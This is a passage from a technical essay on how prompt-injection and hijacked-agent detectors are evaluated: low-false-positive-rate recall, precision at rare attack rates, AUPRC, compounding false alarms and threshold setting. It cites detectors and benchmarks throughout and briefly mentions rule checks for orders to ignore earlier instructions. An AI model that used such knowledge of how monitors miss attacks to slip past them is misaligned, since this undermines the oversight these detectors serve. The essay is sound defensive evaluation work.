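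Tehabsim and colleagues found a larger reversal on Llama-3. Averaged over twelve attack families, AUC was 0.962 for MTK and 0.938 for the linear probe. At thresholds meant to flag 1% of benign prompts, MTK caught 17.4% of attacks and the probe caught 41.6%. The probe also flagged slightly fewer benign prompts, 0.4% compared with 0.6%, so a looser threshold doesn't explain its lead.

Jacob and colleagues tested the detectors at four low false-positive rates, using about 24,000 texts. The first two detectors in the table already existed, and the others are general language models that the team fine-tuned to detect injections.

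| Detector | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | At 0.5% | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| FLAN-T5-base, fine-tuned | 0.971 | 70.7% | 62.9% | 34.7% | 20.8% |
| FLAN-T5-large, fine-tuned | 0.985 | 55.6% | 46.3% | 40.6% | 35.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

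InjecGuard has a much lower AUC than Prompt Guard 1 but catches more injections at a 1% false-positive rate. Jacob and colleagues conclude that InjecGuard is better at low false-positive rates, but in their own figures Prompt Guard 1 is ahead at 0.1%. Of the two fine-tuned FLAN models, the smaller is clearly better at 1% and 0.5%, while the larger is better at the two stricter settings and has the higher AUC.

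The best detector in the table, the team's PromptShield, has the same AUC as the larger Prompt Guard 2 in Meta's test. At a 1% false-positive rate, its recall is close to the 96% that the normal model predicts, but it falls well below the prediction at stricter rates. At 0.1%, the model predicts 84% and the detector catches 65.3% of attacks. At 0.05%, the prediction is 78% and the actual recall is 47.5%.

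### Reporting the low end of the curve

The simplest remedy is to report the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate. Carlini, Chien and colleagues argued for this in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), a paper on privacy attacks that try to work out whether a model's training data included a particular example. They examined a simple attack that guesses "yes" when the model's error on an example is low. It was right 60% of the time on a balanced test, but did no better than chance at any false-positive rate below 20%.

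They also imagined an attack that identifies 0.1% of the people in a dataset with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. This attack seriously breaches the privacy of the people it identifies, but its AUC is barely above 0.5. The simple attack has a higher AUC, even though it can't identify anyone with confidence.

Jacob and colleagues applied the same approach to injection detectors, for a different reason. Most traffic is harmless, so even a small false-positive rate can interrupt many users. They doubted that any model provider would want a detector that blocks 3% of harmless use.

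Measuring detection at a fixed false-positive rate can also show that the detector with the best AUC isn't good enough. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) compared several detectors on a mixture of injection benchmarks that was 88.2% attacks and not meant to resemble real traffic. A language model prompted as a judge had the highest AUC, but no method caught more than 12.5% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, and the worst caught 0.9%. The study concludes that none of the detectors was fit to block texts automatically at a low false-positive rate on this mixture.

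But the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate is only one point on the ROC curve. By that measure, MTK's result on SAA would have looked the same as that of a detector that never catches these attacks. The rate can also change a lot with a few benign texts, because only five in a test set of 500 score above the 1% threshold. Jacob and colleagues' four rates give a better picture, although they chose the thresholds on their test texts and later said they should have used separate data. Some of their zeros appear because they recorded 0% where no threshold below 1.0 would give the target false-positive rate.

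Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve with logarithmic axes. On a linear graph 10 cm wide, false-positive rates up to 1% take up only the first millimetre. On a logarithmic horizontal axis from 0.01% to 100%, the range from 0.01% to 1% takes up half the width, so a reader can see whether a detector catches anything there.

A logarithmic axis has no zero, so it can't show how many attacks a detector catches before its first false alarm. With 500 benign texts, the lowest false-positive rate above zero is 0.2%, so the graph has no measured points to the left of 0.2%. The area under the curve on such a graph also doesn't match the AUC, because equal widths no longer represent equal changes in the false-positive rate.

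Partial AUC keeps the idea of an area but stops at a chosen false-positive rate *f*. If *P* is the area under the curve from 0 to *f*, then *P*/*f* is the average true-positive rate over that range. *P* itself can't exceed *f*, so a perfect detector has a partial AUC of only 0.01 up to a false-positive rate of 1%. McClish, who proposed partial AUC in 1989, rescaled it to make it easier to read:

standardized partial AUC = ½ × [1 + (P − f²/2) / (f − f²/2)]

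Here f²/2 is the area under the diagonal up to *f*, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For Prompt Guard 1, recall can't exceed 21.2% below a false-positive rate of 1%, so its standardized value up to that limit is at most 0.60. For the larger Prompt Guard 2, the AUC alone implies a standardized value of at least 0.87, even after allowing for rounding. This difference is hard to see in their ordinary AUCs, which are 0.987 and 0.998.

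*LeakBoost (2026)*, another study of privacy attacks, reports partial AUC together with the true-positive rate at low false-positive rates, arguing that an area over a range is more stable than a single point. But an operator running at a 1% false-positive rate gets the true-positive rate at that threshold, while partial AUC averages it over all stricter thresholds as well.

The result also depends on where the range ends. For the two imagined curves, the standardized partial AUC up to 5% is 0.85 for A and 0.49 for B. A is still ahead if the range ends at 20%, but B is ahead if it ends at 30%. An evaluator who sets the limit after seeing the curves can choose which detector comes out ahead. The limit should be based on the number of false alarms the application can tolerate.

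## How many alerts are real when attacks are rare?

Precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, depends on how common attacks are as well as on the detector's error rates. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks, and the larger Prompt Guard 2 model screens them. At its published true-positive rate of 97.5% and false-positive rate of 1%, it flags about 97 attacks and 999 benign requests, so only 9% of its alerts are real. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and benign texts, the same rates give a precision of 99%.

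### Precision from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule converts the chance that a detector flags an attack into the chance that a flagged text is an attack:

P(attack | flagged) = P(flagged | attack) × P(attack) / P(flagged)

The first term on the right is the true-positive rate, and P(attack) is the prevalence, π. Flagged texts are either caught attacks, which make up π × TPR of all texts, or false alarms, which make up (1 − π) × FPR. Therefore:

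precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The table applies this to 100,000 texts at Prompt Guard 2's rates.

| Prevalence | Attacks | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 48,750 | 500 | 99.0% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 975 | 990 | 49.6% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 97.5 | 999 | 8.9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9.75 | 1,000 | 1.0% |

The AUC is the same in all four rows. The calculation assumes that only the number of attacks changes, not the kinds of texts.

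Dividing true alerts by false alerts gives a version that is easier to work out in one's head:

true alerts / false alerts = (TPR / FPR) × π / (1 − π)

Prompt Guard 2 is 97.5 times as likely to flag an attack as a benign text. If there are 999 benign texts for each attack, it raises about ten false alerts for every true one.

An operator who wants a precision of *P* can solve for the false-positive rate:

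FPR = TPR × π / (1 − π) × (1 − P) / P

If 0.1% of texts are attacks, a detector that catches 97.5% of them needs a false-positive rate no higher than 0.098%, or about one benign text in 1,000, for at least half of its alerts to be real. For nine in ten alerts to be real, it can flag only about one benign text in 9,200.

In practice, a stricter threshold also catches fewer attacks. The table shows how many fewer, based on the rates that Jacob and colleagues measured for PromptShield and again assuming 100 attacks among 100,000 texts.

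| FPR | Attacks caught | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.5% | 88 | 500 | 15.0% |
| 0.1% | 65 | 100 | 39.5% |
| 0.05% | 48 | 50 | 48.7% |

At the strictest setting, nearly half of the alerts are real, but the detector misses more than half of the attacks. The estimate for this setting is also the least certain, because the test had about 24,000 texts and at most a dozen benign ones scored above the threshold.

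### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Security researchers faced this problem long before language models. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit how well a system can detect break-ins from computer logs. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare something is when judging the evidence for it.

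The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), describes a hypothetical small site that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so 1 record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. Even a system that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If the detection rate drops to 70% at that false-positive rate, 58% of alarms are still real. But if the system catches every intrusion with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are.

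Axelsson also asked how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate. He found no experiments on intrusion detection, but studies of power stations and factories suggested that most operators would stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. On that evidence, a person reviewing Prompt Guard 2's alerts in the chatbot example would soon stop checking them closely.

The texts that a detector passes, on the other hand, are almost all benign. In the chatbot example, attacks make up 0.0025% of the passed requests, but they would make up only 0.1% even if the detector passed everything. A vendor's claim that "99.99% of passed texts are safe" therefore mostly reflects how rare attacks are.

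### High AUC, mostly false alerts

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors that look for attacks or other anomalies in the records of agents' actions. In test sets with both classes, attacks or anomalies made up between 16.5% and 86.3% of the samples. None of the evaluations varied this share. (The search wasn't systematic and may have missed some.)

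Abbasi and colleagues then tested several detectors on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent sessions, and calculated their precision at lower attack rates. One detector was a logistic regression based on which tools an agent called and ten other features, such as the number of calls and the length of the tools' outputs. Its threshold was set to catch 80% of the hijacked sessions in the training data. On the test sessions, it had an AUC of 0.879, caught 77.1% of hijacks and flagged 19.2% of the sessions that weren't hijacked.

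The test pool had 831 hijacked sessions and 825 others, and about 80% of the alerts in it were real. If only 2% of sessions were hijacked, the same detector's precision would be 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% were hijacked, its precision would be 0.4%. Precision would also vary within the range of attack shares in the audit. It would be 44% on a test set with 16.5% attacks and 96% on one with 86.3%. Precision figures from two papers with such different attack shares therefore can't show which detector is better.

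Precision also depends on how many of the benign sessions resemble attacks. The logistic regression flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions but 38.7% of these "hard negatives". At a 2% attack rate, its precision is 11.7% if all the benign sessions are ordinary and 3.9% if all are hard negatives. The 7.6% figure is for a mixture in which 27% of the benign sessions are hard negatives.

Abbasi and colleagues conclude that the mix matters as much as the attack rate. This seems too strong, because their own rates imply a precision of 31% when 10% of traffic is attacks and 3.9% when 1% is, a wider range than the mix produces. But an operator usually knows neither the attack rate nor the mix, and traffic can combine rare attacks with many hard negatives.

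They also tested AlignmentCheck, a prompt released by Meta for checking with a language model whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. With Llama 3.3 70B as the model, it had an AUC of 0.930 on AgentDojo. Its built-in decision rule flagged 90.0% of the hijacked sessions and 17.3% of the benign ones, which gives a precision of 9.6% at a 2% attack rate. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the false-positive rate was 3.8% and the precision was 32%, but the precision fell to 5.4% on AgentDrift.

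*PIDS-Bench* found the same effect in detectors that read single prompts. With nine benign prompts for each attack, the fine-tuned DeBERTa detector had a precision of 89.3% and the DistilBERT one 81.3%. With 999 benign prompts for each attack, precision fell to 7.0% and 3.8%. The odds formula reproduces this drop. The first pair of figures implies that DeBERTa was about 75 times as likely to flag an attack as a benign prompt, and DistilBERT about 39 times as likely. Dividing these ratios by 999 gives the odds that an alert is real, which match the second pair of precisions.

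### How common are attacks in real traffic?

The evidence for any particular prevalence, including the 0.1% used above, is weak. Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day and admitted that real figures were hard to get. Abbasi and colleagues used attack rates from 1% to 10%, but the size of their test pool determined the lower limit, and they call the real share of hijacked sessions "small and unknown". *PIDS-Bench* calls 999 benign prompts per attack realistic. Prevalence could easily differ by more than a factor of ten between a public chatbot that people like to test and an assistant used inside one company.

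*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against deception, recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of prevalences for this reason. In its example, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and interferes with 1% of benign interactions has a precision of 47.6% when 1% of interactions are attacks. When attacks are ten times rarer, the false-positive rate must fall to 0.1% to keep precision nearly the same, at 47.4%.

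An operator might try to estimate the prevalence from the share of texts that the detector flags:

π = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the chatbot example, the detector flags 1.0965% of requests, and the formula correctly gives an attack rate of 0.1%. If the false-positive rate on this traffic were 1.1% instead of the 1% the operator assumes, the formula would give 0.2%, double the true rate. When attacks are rare, a small error in the false-positive rate can easily be larger than the attack rate the operator is trying to estimate.

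Reviewing a random sample of alerts avoids the problem, because it measures precision directly. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) describes a similar review for a general security product. Customers in 208 organizations graded 1,088 alerts, and 80.1% were correct. Some grades were ambiguous, and the study didn't measure prompt-injection detection, but the same method would work there. Multiplying the precision by the share of texts flagged gives the share of texts that are detected attacks. Prevalence is at least this high, since reviewers of alerts never see the attacks that the detector missed.

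A developer can also raise the prevalence of attacks among screened texts by being more selective about what to screen. *Evaluating Deception* suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 texts come just before an agent sends money or data, and these include 80 of the 100 attacks. At Prompt Guard 2's rates, screening only these texts gives 78 true alerts and 99 false ones, a precision of 44% instead of 9%. The other 20 attacks go unscreened, which is acceptable only if they can't do much harm.

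### The area under the precision-recall curve

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at each threshold. The area under it, AUPRC, is a popular alternative to AUC when attacks are rare. A common way to calculate it, average precision, adds up the precision at each step, weighted by the increase in recall:

AUPRC = sum of (TPRₖ − TPRₖ₋₁) × precisionₖ

In the ten-text example, each attack the detector catches raises recall by a quarter, so the AUPRC is the average of the precision values at the four attacks. Those values are 1/1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/7, and their average is 0.747.

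Unlike AUC, AUPRC changes with prevalence. With 100 copies of each benign text, the four precisions become 100%, 2.0%, 2.9% and 1.3%, and the AUPRC falls to 0.27 while the AUC stays at 0.792. A detector that scores texts at random has an AUPRC of about the prevalence, so a value of 0.60 is close to guessing on a test set with 55% attacks but far better than guessing on one with 1%. AUPRC values from test sets with different attack shares can't be meaningfully compared without a correction.

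Siblini and colleagues published a method in 2020 for adjusting precision to a different prevalence, and Abbasi and colleagues use it. The evaluator keeps the true-positive and false-positive rates from the test set, chooses a reference prevalence, and calculates each precision with Bayes' formula. For the ten texts, a reference prevalence of 4/604 gives the same 0.27 as copying the benign texts.

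The correction uses every attack in the test set. In an earlier version of their study, Abbasi and colleagues discarded attacks until only 2% of the sessions were hijacked, and the uncertainty interval for the logistic regression was 2.46 times as wide. But the correction can't supply benign texts the evaluator never collected. In the ten-text example, 0.25 of the 0.27 comes from the top attack, whose precision is 100% only because none of the six benign texts happened to score higher.

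These are the corrected values for three of the detectors on AgentDrift. The last column is the precision at the threshold based on training attacks.

| Detector | AUC | AUPRC at 10% attacks | AUPRC at 2% | AUPRC at 1% | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.879 | 0.523 | 0.232 | 0.156 | 7.6% |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.936 | 0.699 | 0.382 | 0.265 | 23.8% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama | 0.856 | 0.338 | 0.089 | 0.048 | 8.3% |
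| Random scores | 0.500 | 0.102 | 0.022 | 0.011 | 2.0% |

At a 2% attack rate, the logistic regression has more than twice AlignmentCheck's AUPRC. But at these thresholds, both catch about 77% of attacks, and AlignmentCheck has slightly higher precision. The logistic regression's advantage is at stricter thresholds, where it would catch fewer attacks. AUPRC still averages over thresholds, so it can mislead an operator about how a detector performs at the threshold in use.

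An AUPRC from a test set with many attacks can look as reassuring as an AUC. The *PIDS-Bench* test set is 53% attacks, and the detectors tested on it had an AUPRC near 0.998. At 999 benign prompts per attack, their precision was 7.0% or less.

### The case against always preferring AUPRC

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue against the common claim that AUPRC is the better measure whenever one class is much rarer than the other. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 containing the claim. Of these, 167 cited nothing for it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't contain it.

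Their argument starts by writing both areas as averages over the attacks' scores, with each score serving as the threshold in turn:

AUC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (FPR / share of all texts flagged)

Apart from the fixed factor 1 − π, the two differ only in that AUPRC divides by the share of texts flagged. This share is small at high thresholds, so AUPRC penalizes false alarms there much more heavily.

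Among the ten texts, for example, the detector twice ranks a benign text directly above an attack. The question quoting an injection (0.93) outscores the role-play prompt (0.90), and the README file (0.40) outscores the harmful request split into innocent-looking parts (0.35). Swapping either pair would raise the AUC from 0.792 to 0.833, but the AUPRC would rise by 0.083 for the first swap and only 0.024 for the second.

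McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUC and AUPRC should depend on which mistakes matter rather than on how rare attacks are. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms do serious harm and fairness between groups isn't a concern, and AUC when misses do serious harm or when nobody knows yet how the model will be used.

Their concern about fairness comes from a proof that AUPRC can favour groups in which positives are more common. The proof assumes that, in the group where positives are rarer, scores are true probabilities and prevalence approaches zero. In a simulation with prevalences of 5% and 1%, choosing model changes by AUPRC mainly helped the 5% group, and under one procedure it made the model worse for the 1% group. Results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, but tended to show the same pattern where prevalences differed more.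 Similarly, if a team screens both chat messages and emails, and attacks are much more common in chat, selecting a detector by its overall AUPRC may improve detection in chat and neglect the emails.

When a detector has a strict limit on false alarms, AUPRC emphasizes the more relevant end of the score range. This is a reason to use it in many injection settings, though not the usual one. The advice is harder to apply to an agent that can make bank transfers, because misses are expensive and users won't tolerate many interruptions. For that agent's operator, the true-positive rate at the chosen false-positive rate, along with the precision at a few stated prevalences, is more directly useful than AUROC or AUPRC.

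McDermott and colleagues also reject the complaint that AUC is misleadingly high when attacks are rare. They argue that the absolute value doesn't matter for comparing models. This is fair for a researcher choosing between two models, but it doesn't help someone who reads "AUC 0.98" in a product description and expects most alerts to be real.

### False alarms over many decisions

So far, each text has counted as one decision. A detector may make hundreds of decisions about a single document, and an agent may read dozens of tool outputs during one task. If each decision on benign content has a chance *p* of a false alarm, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *N* decisions is:

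1 − (1 − p)^N

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in its own detector, DeFuse, which looks for injections that lie dormant until a later event, such as the user saying "thanks". DeFuse splits a document into overlapping windows of 15 words, starting a new one every five words, and uses the highest window score as the document's score. A 2,000-word document with an inserted attack has 402 windows. With a false-positive rate of 1% per window, the formula gives a 98% chance of at least one false alarm.

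To keep the document's false-positive rate at α, each window needs a rate of:

1 − (1 − α)^(1/N)

For a 1% rate over 402 windows, this is 0.0025%, or one window in 40,000.

Szczepaniak and colleagues measured false alarms on 500 benign documents of each length, at a fixed threshold of 0.5. The predictions in the table use a false-alarm rate of 2% per window, chosen to fit their measurements. Benign documents have four fewer windows than documents with an inserted attack.

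| Words | Windows | Predicted FPR | Measured FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 4.0% | 6.4% | 1.0000 |
| 50 | 8 | 14.9% | 17.0% | 1.0000 |
| 100 | 18 | 30.5% | 30.6% | 0.9999 |
| 250 | 48 | 62.1% | 58.4% | 0.9997 |
| 500 | 98 | 86.2% | 85.6% | 0.9996 |
| 1,000 | 198 | 98.2% | 98.4% | 0.9986 |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.9978 |

The AUC hardly changes, because longer documents raise the highest scores of benign texts but rarely lift them above those of the attacks. At the fixed threshold, however, the detector flags every benign document instead of one in 16.

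The formula fits surprisingly well, given that neighbouring windows share ten of their 15 words. One likely reason is that the documents were all slices of the same pool of emails, so none was much more prone to false alarms than another. The fit supports the predicted growth in false alarms with length, but it doesn't confirm the 2% rate per window, which could be higher in reality because the windows overlap.

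Agent tasks are a harder test of the independence assumption. Liu replayed 97 benign AgentDojo tasks with 339 tool outputs (about 3.5 per task) and 675 tasks from τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, with 1,533 outputs (about 2.3 per task). A task counts as stopped if the detector flags any of its outputs. The table compares the measured share of stopped tasks with the share the formula predicts from the average number of outputs per task.

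| Detector and benchmark | Outputs flagged | Tasks stopped, predicted | Tasks stopped, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1, AgentDojo | 3.5% | 12% | 12.4% |
| ProtectAI v2, AgentDojo | 30.1% | 71% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard, AgentDojo | 29.5% | 71% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1, AgentDojo | 31.9% | 74% | 53.6% |
| ProtectAI v2, τ-bench | 66.9% | 92% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard, τ-bench | 11.0% | 23% | 20.9% |

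Most measured figures are lower than predicted. Part of the gap may come from differences in task length. If outputs are flagged independently, unequal lengths reduce the share of tasks stopped, because each additional output adds less to the risk of a stop than the one before.

But length can't explain the differences between detectors on the same tasks. On AgentDojo, ProtectAI v2 wrongly flagged 102 outputs, which stopped 67 tasks, and PIGuard wrongly flagged 100, which stopped 58. Prompt Guard 1 wrongly flagged the most outputs, 108, but stopped the fewest tasks, 52. The gap between ProtectAI v2 and PIGuard could be chance, since their 95% intervals, 60–78% and 51–70%, overlap. Prompt Guard 1's lower task count is stronger evidence that false alarms cluster in certain tasks.

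The formula gives a rough upper estimate here. By this estimate, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate per output would stop 3.5% of benign tasks with 3.5 outputs and 63% of those with 100 outputs. If one in 1,000 of the 100-output tasks contained an attack, fewer than two in 1,000 of the stopped tasks would contain one. A developer can get a better estimate by replaying the agent's own benign tasks and counting how many the detector stops.

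Because false alarms cluster, the average also doesn't show which users they affect. If a user's routine task always produces a message that the detector flags, such as "Password updated." for PIGuard, the detector will stop that task every time, while other users may never notice the detector.

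## How is a threshold chosen, and does its false-positive rate hold on real traffic?

A threshold that flags 1% of benign texts in a test may flag far more, or fewer, on real traffic. In experiments by Tehabsim and colleagues, thresholds meant to flag 5% of benign prompts flagged as many as 30% of prompts from real users. A developer also has to choose a target rate, and the usual rules for choosing it are based on very different assumptions.

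### Rules for setting a threshold

Leaving the threshold at 0.5 makes sense if the score is the true probability of an attack and a false alarm is as bad as a miss. By the same reasoning as in Hand's argument, flagging a text has a lower expected loss than passing it when its probability of being an attack, *p*, is above C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), where C_FP is the loss from a false alarm and C_FN the loss from a miss. This ratio is 0.5 only if the two losses are equal.

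The probability also has to reflect how common attacks are in the traffic. A detector trained on equal numbers of attacks and benign texts may give 0.5 to a text that is equally likely to appear in either group. If one text in 1,000 in real traffic is an attack, the chance that this text is an attack is 0.1%.

Many evaluations instead choose the threshold with the highest F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

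F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is twice the number of attacks caught, divided by the number of flagged texts plus the number of attacks. Flagging one more text adds 1 to the denominator, and adds 2 to the numerator if the text is an attack. If the text has probability *p* of being an attack, flagging it raises F1 on average when 2*p* is greater than the current F1. The threshold that maximizes F1 is therefore a probability equal to half the highest F1. A detector whose highest F1 is near 1 gets a threshold near 50%, which is the right choice if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If the highest F1 is 0.4, the threshold is 20%, which is the right choice if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. The relative weight of the two errors thus depends on the detector's highest F1, not on how much harm each error does to the operator.

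In *GATE AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) evaluate their own company's detector, and their results show that F1 may reveal little about false alarms. On 16 public benchmarks, the threshold with the highest F1 (98.7%) had a false-positive rate of 4.2%. A stricter threshold cut the false-positive rate to 1.0% and lowered F1 only to 97.4%. False alarms had little effect on F1 because about 73% of the texts were attacks. The best threshold also varied widely across five rounds of cross-validation, from 0.20 to 0.65, which Goehausen and Sousa call tight clustering, while F1 stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%.

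Another rule maximizes Youden's index, which is TPR − FPR. In the ten-text example, this rule and the F1 rule both give a threshold of 0.62. With 100 copies of each benign text, the F1 threshold rises to 0.97, but the Youden threshold stays at 0.62 because TPR and FPR don't depend on prevalence. Under the Youden rule, catching another 1% of attacks justifies flagging up to another 1% of benign texts. If there are 999 benign texts for each attack, a one-for-one trade of these percentages makes sense only if a missed attack is at least 999 times as harmful as a false alarm.

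A team with a fixed limit α on the false-positive rate can set the threshold using only benign texts. It scores a calibration set of these texts and picks the 1 − α quantile, the score that a share α of them reach. With 1,000 texts and a limit of 1%, that is the tenth-highest score. This works only if future benign texts score like the ones in the calibration set. Unnoticed attacks in the set can also raise the threshold. If five of the ten highest-scoring texts are jailbreaks, the threshold will flag only about 0.5% of benign texts, and the detector will miss more attacks than it would with a threshold that flags 1%.

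### Choosing by cost

The remaining rule looks for the lowest expected cost per text, which is Hand's loss formula with the two costs written out:

cost = π × C_FN × (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) × C_FP × FPR

Lowering the threshold a little reduces the first term and raises the second. It is worth doing as long as

(increase in TPR) / (increase in FPR) > (1 − π) × C_FP / (π × C_FN)

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve. If the curve is smooth and concave, expected loss is lowest at the threshold where this slope equals the right side.

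The table shows this calculation for two applications, using the rates that Jacob and colleagues measured for PromptShield. Each application receives 100,000 texts, including 100 attacks. For the chatbot, a false alarm costs $1 in annoyed users and a missed jailbreak costs $10. For an agent that can send money, a false alarm costs $5 because an employee has to check the task, and a missed injection costs $2,000. The costs are invented, and the cost of a miss is averaged over all missed attacks, including those that would have failed anyway.

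| FPR | TPR | Total cost, chatbot | Total cost, payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0% | $1,000 | $200,000 |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | $575 | $105,250 |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | $447 | $69,900 |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | $622 | $26,900 |
| 1% | 94.8% | $1,051 | $15,400 |

For the chatbot, the right side of the formula is 999 × 1/10, or about 100. Raising the false-positive rate from 0.05% to 0.1% catches another 17.8% of attacks. That is a slope of 356, well above 100, so the increase is worthwhile. The slope from 0.1% to 0.5% is only 56, so the operator should stop at 0.1%. At 1%, the detector would be slightly worse than having no detector.

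For the payment agent, the right side is 999 × 5/2,000, or about 2.5. The ROC curve still has a slope of 14 on the last step, from a false-positive rate of 0.5% to 1%, so the best threshold may be looser than the one at 1%, but not by much. A threshold that caught every attack would cost less than the one at 1% only if it flagged less than 3.1% of benign texts.

These answers depend heavily on prevalence, which operators rarely know. The cheapest setting in the table is 0.5% if one in 10,000 texts sent to the payment agent is an attack, but 0.1% if one in 100,000 is. A tenfold error in the estimated damage would change the threshold just as much. A fixed limit on false alarms avoids these estimates, but it still implies a tradeoff between misses and false alarms that the team may never have worked out.

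Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, argue that detection is better treated as a problem of choosing a threshold when some errors are worse than others than as ordinary classification. They trained several detectors, chose each one's threshold by macro-F1 (the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for benign texts), and kept that threshold fixed across all test sets. Separately, they measured the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

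On each of the four test sets, the detector with the highest macro-F1 was not the best at a 1% false-positive rate. The table compares that detector with another from the study. "Rules" are hand-written checks for signs such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, and TF-IDF is a simple model based on word frequencies.

| Test set | Highest macro-F1 | Its TPR at 1% FPR | Other detector | Its TPR at 1% FPR |
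|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | RoBERTa with rules, 0.954 | 56.3% | DeBERTa, 0.935 | 74.4% |
| HarmBench attacks, Alpaca instructions | DeBERTa, 0.753 | 33.7% | RoBERTa with rules, 0.750 | 45.6% |
| Injections, NotInject prompts | TF-IDF, 0.808 | 23.2% | DeBERTa, 0.731 | 35.2% |
| Qualifire injection benchmark | Text embeddings with rules, 0.730 | 6.3% | RoBERTa with rules, 0.637 | 11.8% |

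Some of these differences could be chance. DeBERTa's 35.2% is an average over three training splits with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

Akinrele and Gowda suspect that poorly calibrated scores are largely to blame, though they say they didn't test this directly. Poor calibration could explain bad results at a fixed threshold, but not a low true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, which they read off the ROC curve. That curve depends only on the order of the scores, so these detectors must have ranked some benign texts above many of the attacks.

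### How many benign texts does a low rate require?

Akinrele and Gowda chose their thresholds on 149 prompts, of which 41 were benign. One false alarm among those 41 is a false-positive rate of 2.4%, so the set is too small to choose a threshold for a 1% rate.

Even 500 benign texts give only a rough estimate of a false-positive rate near 1%, since 1% of 500 is five texts. A detector whose true rate is exactly 1% will usually flag between one and ten of the 500, for a measured rate of 0.2% to 2%. If a detector flags five, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is 0.3% to 2.3%.

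Tehabsim and colleagues' results show this kind of scatter. At thresholds meant to flag 1% of benign prompts, false alarms among their 500 test prompts ranged from two to ten across 20 combinations of a detector and a chat model. A ranking of the detectors by these realized rates would mostly reflect noise.

A result of zero false alarms is also less reassuring than it looks. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* texts is (1 − f)^n. The highest rate at which this chance is still at least 5% is:

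1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

NotInject has 339 benign prompts, so if a detector flags none of them, its false-positive rate on such prompts is probably below about 0.9%. The true rate could still be about nine times an operator's limit of 0.1%.

The next table shows roughly how many benign texts a test needs to establish, with 95% confidence, that the false-positive rate is below 1% or 0.1%. Each false alarm in the test raises the number needed.

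| False alarms in the test | Texts needed for 1% | Texts needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,740 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 10,500 |
| 10 | 1,700 | 17,000 |

Good detectors often fail the smallest tests. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing a test that allows no false alarms on 299 benign texts, but a 76% chance of passing one that allows up to ten on 1,700. Estimating the rate to within a fifth of its value takes about 9,500 benign texts if the rate is 1% and 96,000 if it is 0.1%.

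The threshold has sampling error. If a developer sets a 1% limit by using the tenth-highest of 1,000 benign scores, the true false-positive rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%. For a limit of 0.1%, the threshold would be the highest score, and the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.37%. The developer needs a second set of benign texts to check the rate, because the threshold was chosen to flag exactly the intended share of the first set.

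All these figures assume that the texts are independent and come from the traffic in question. A thousand prompts provide less information if they come from only ten users, or if many are near-copies of one prompt, than if they are unrelated.

### From curated prompts to real users

More texts don't help if they are the wrong kind, as PIGuard's very different false-positive rates on BIPIA and AgentDojo showed. Tehabsim and colleagues studied a common version of this problem, in which a developer sets the threshold on a tidy public dataset and then runs the detector on real users' prompts.

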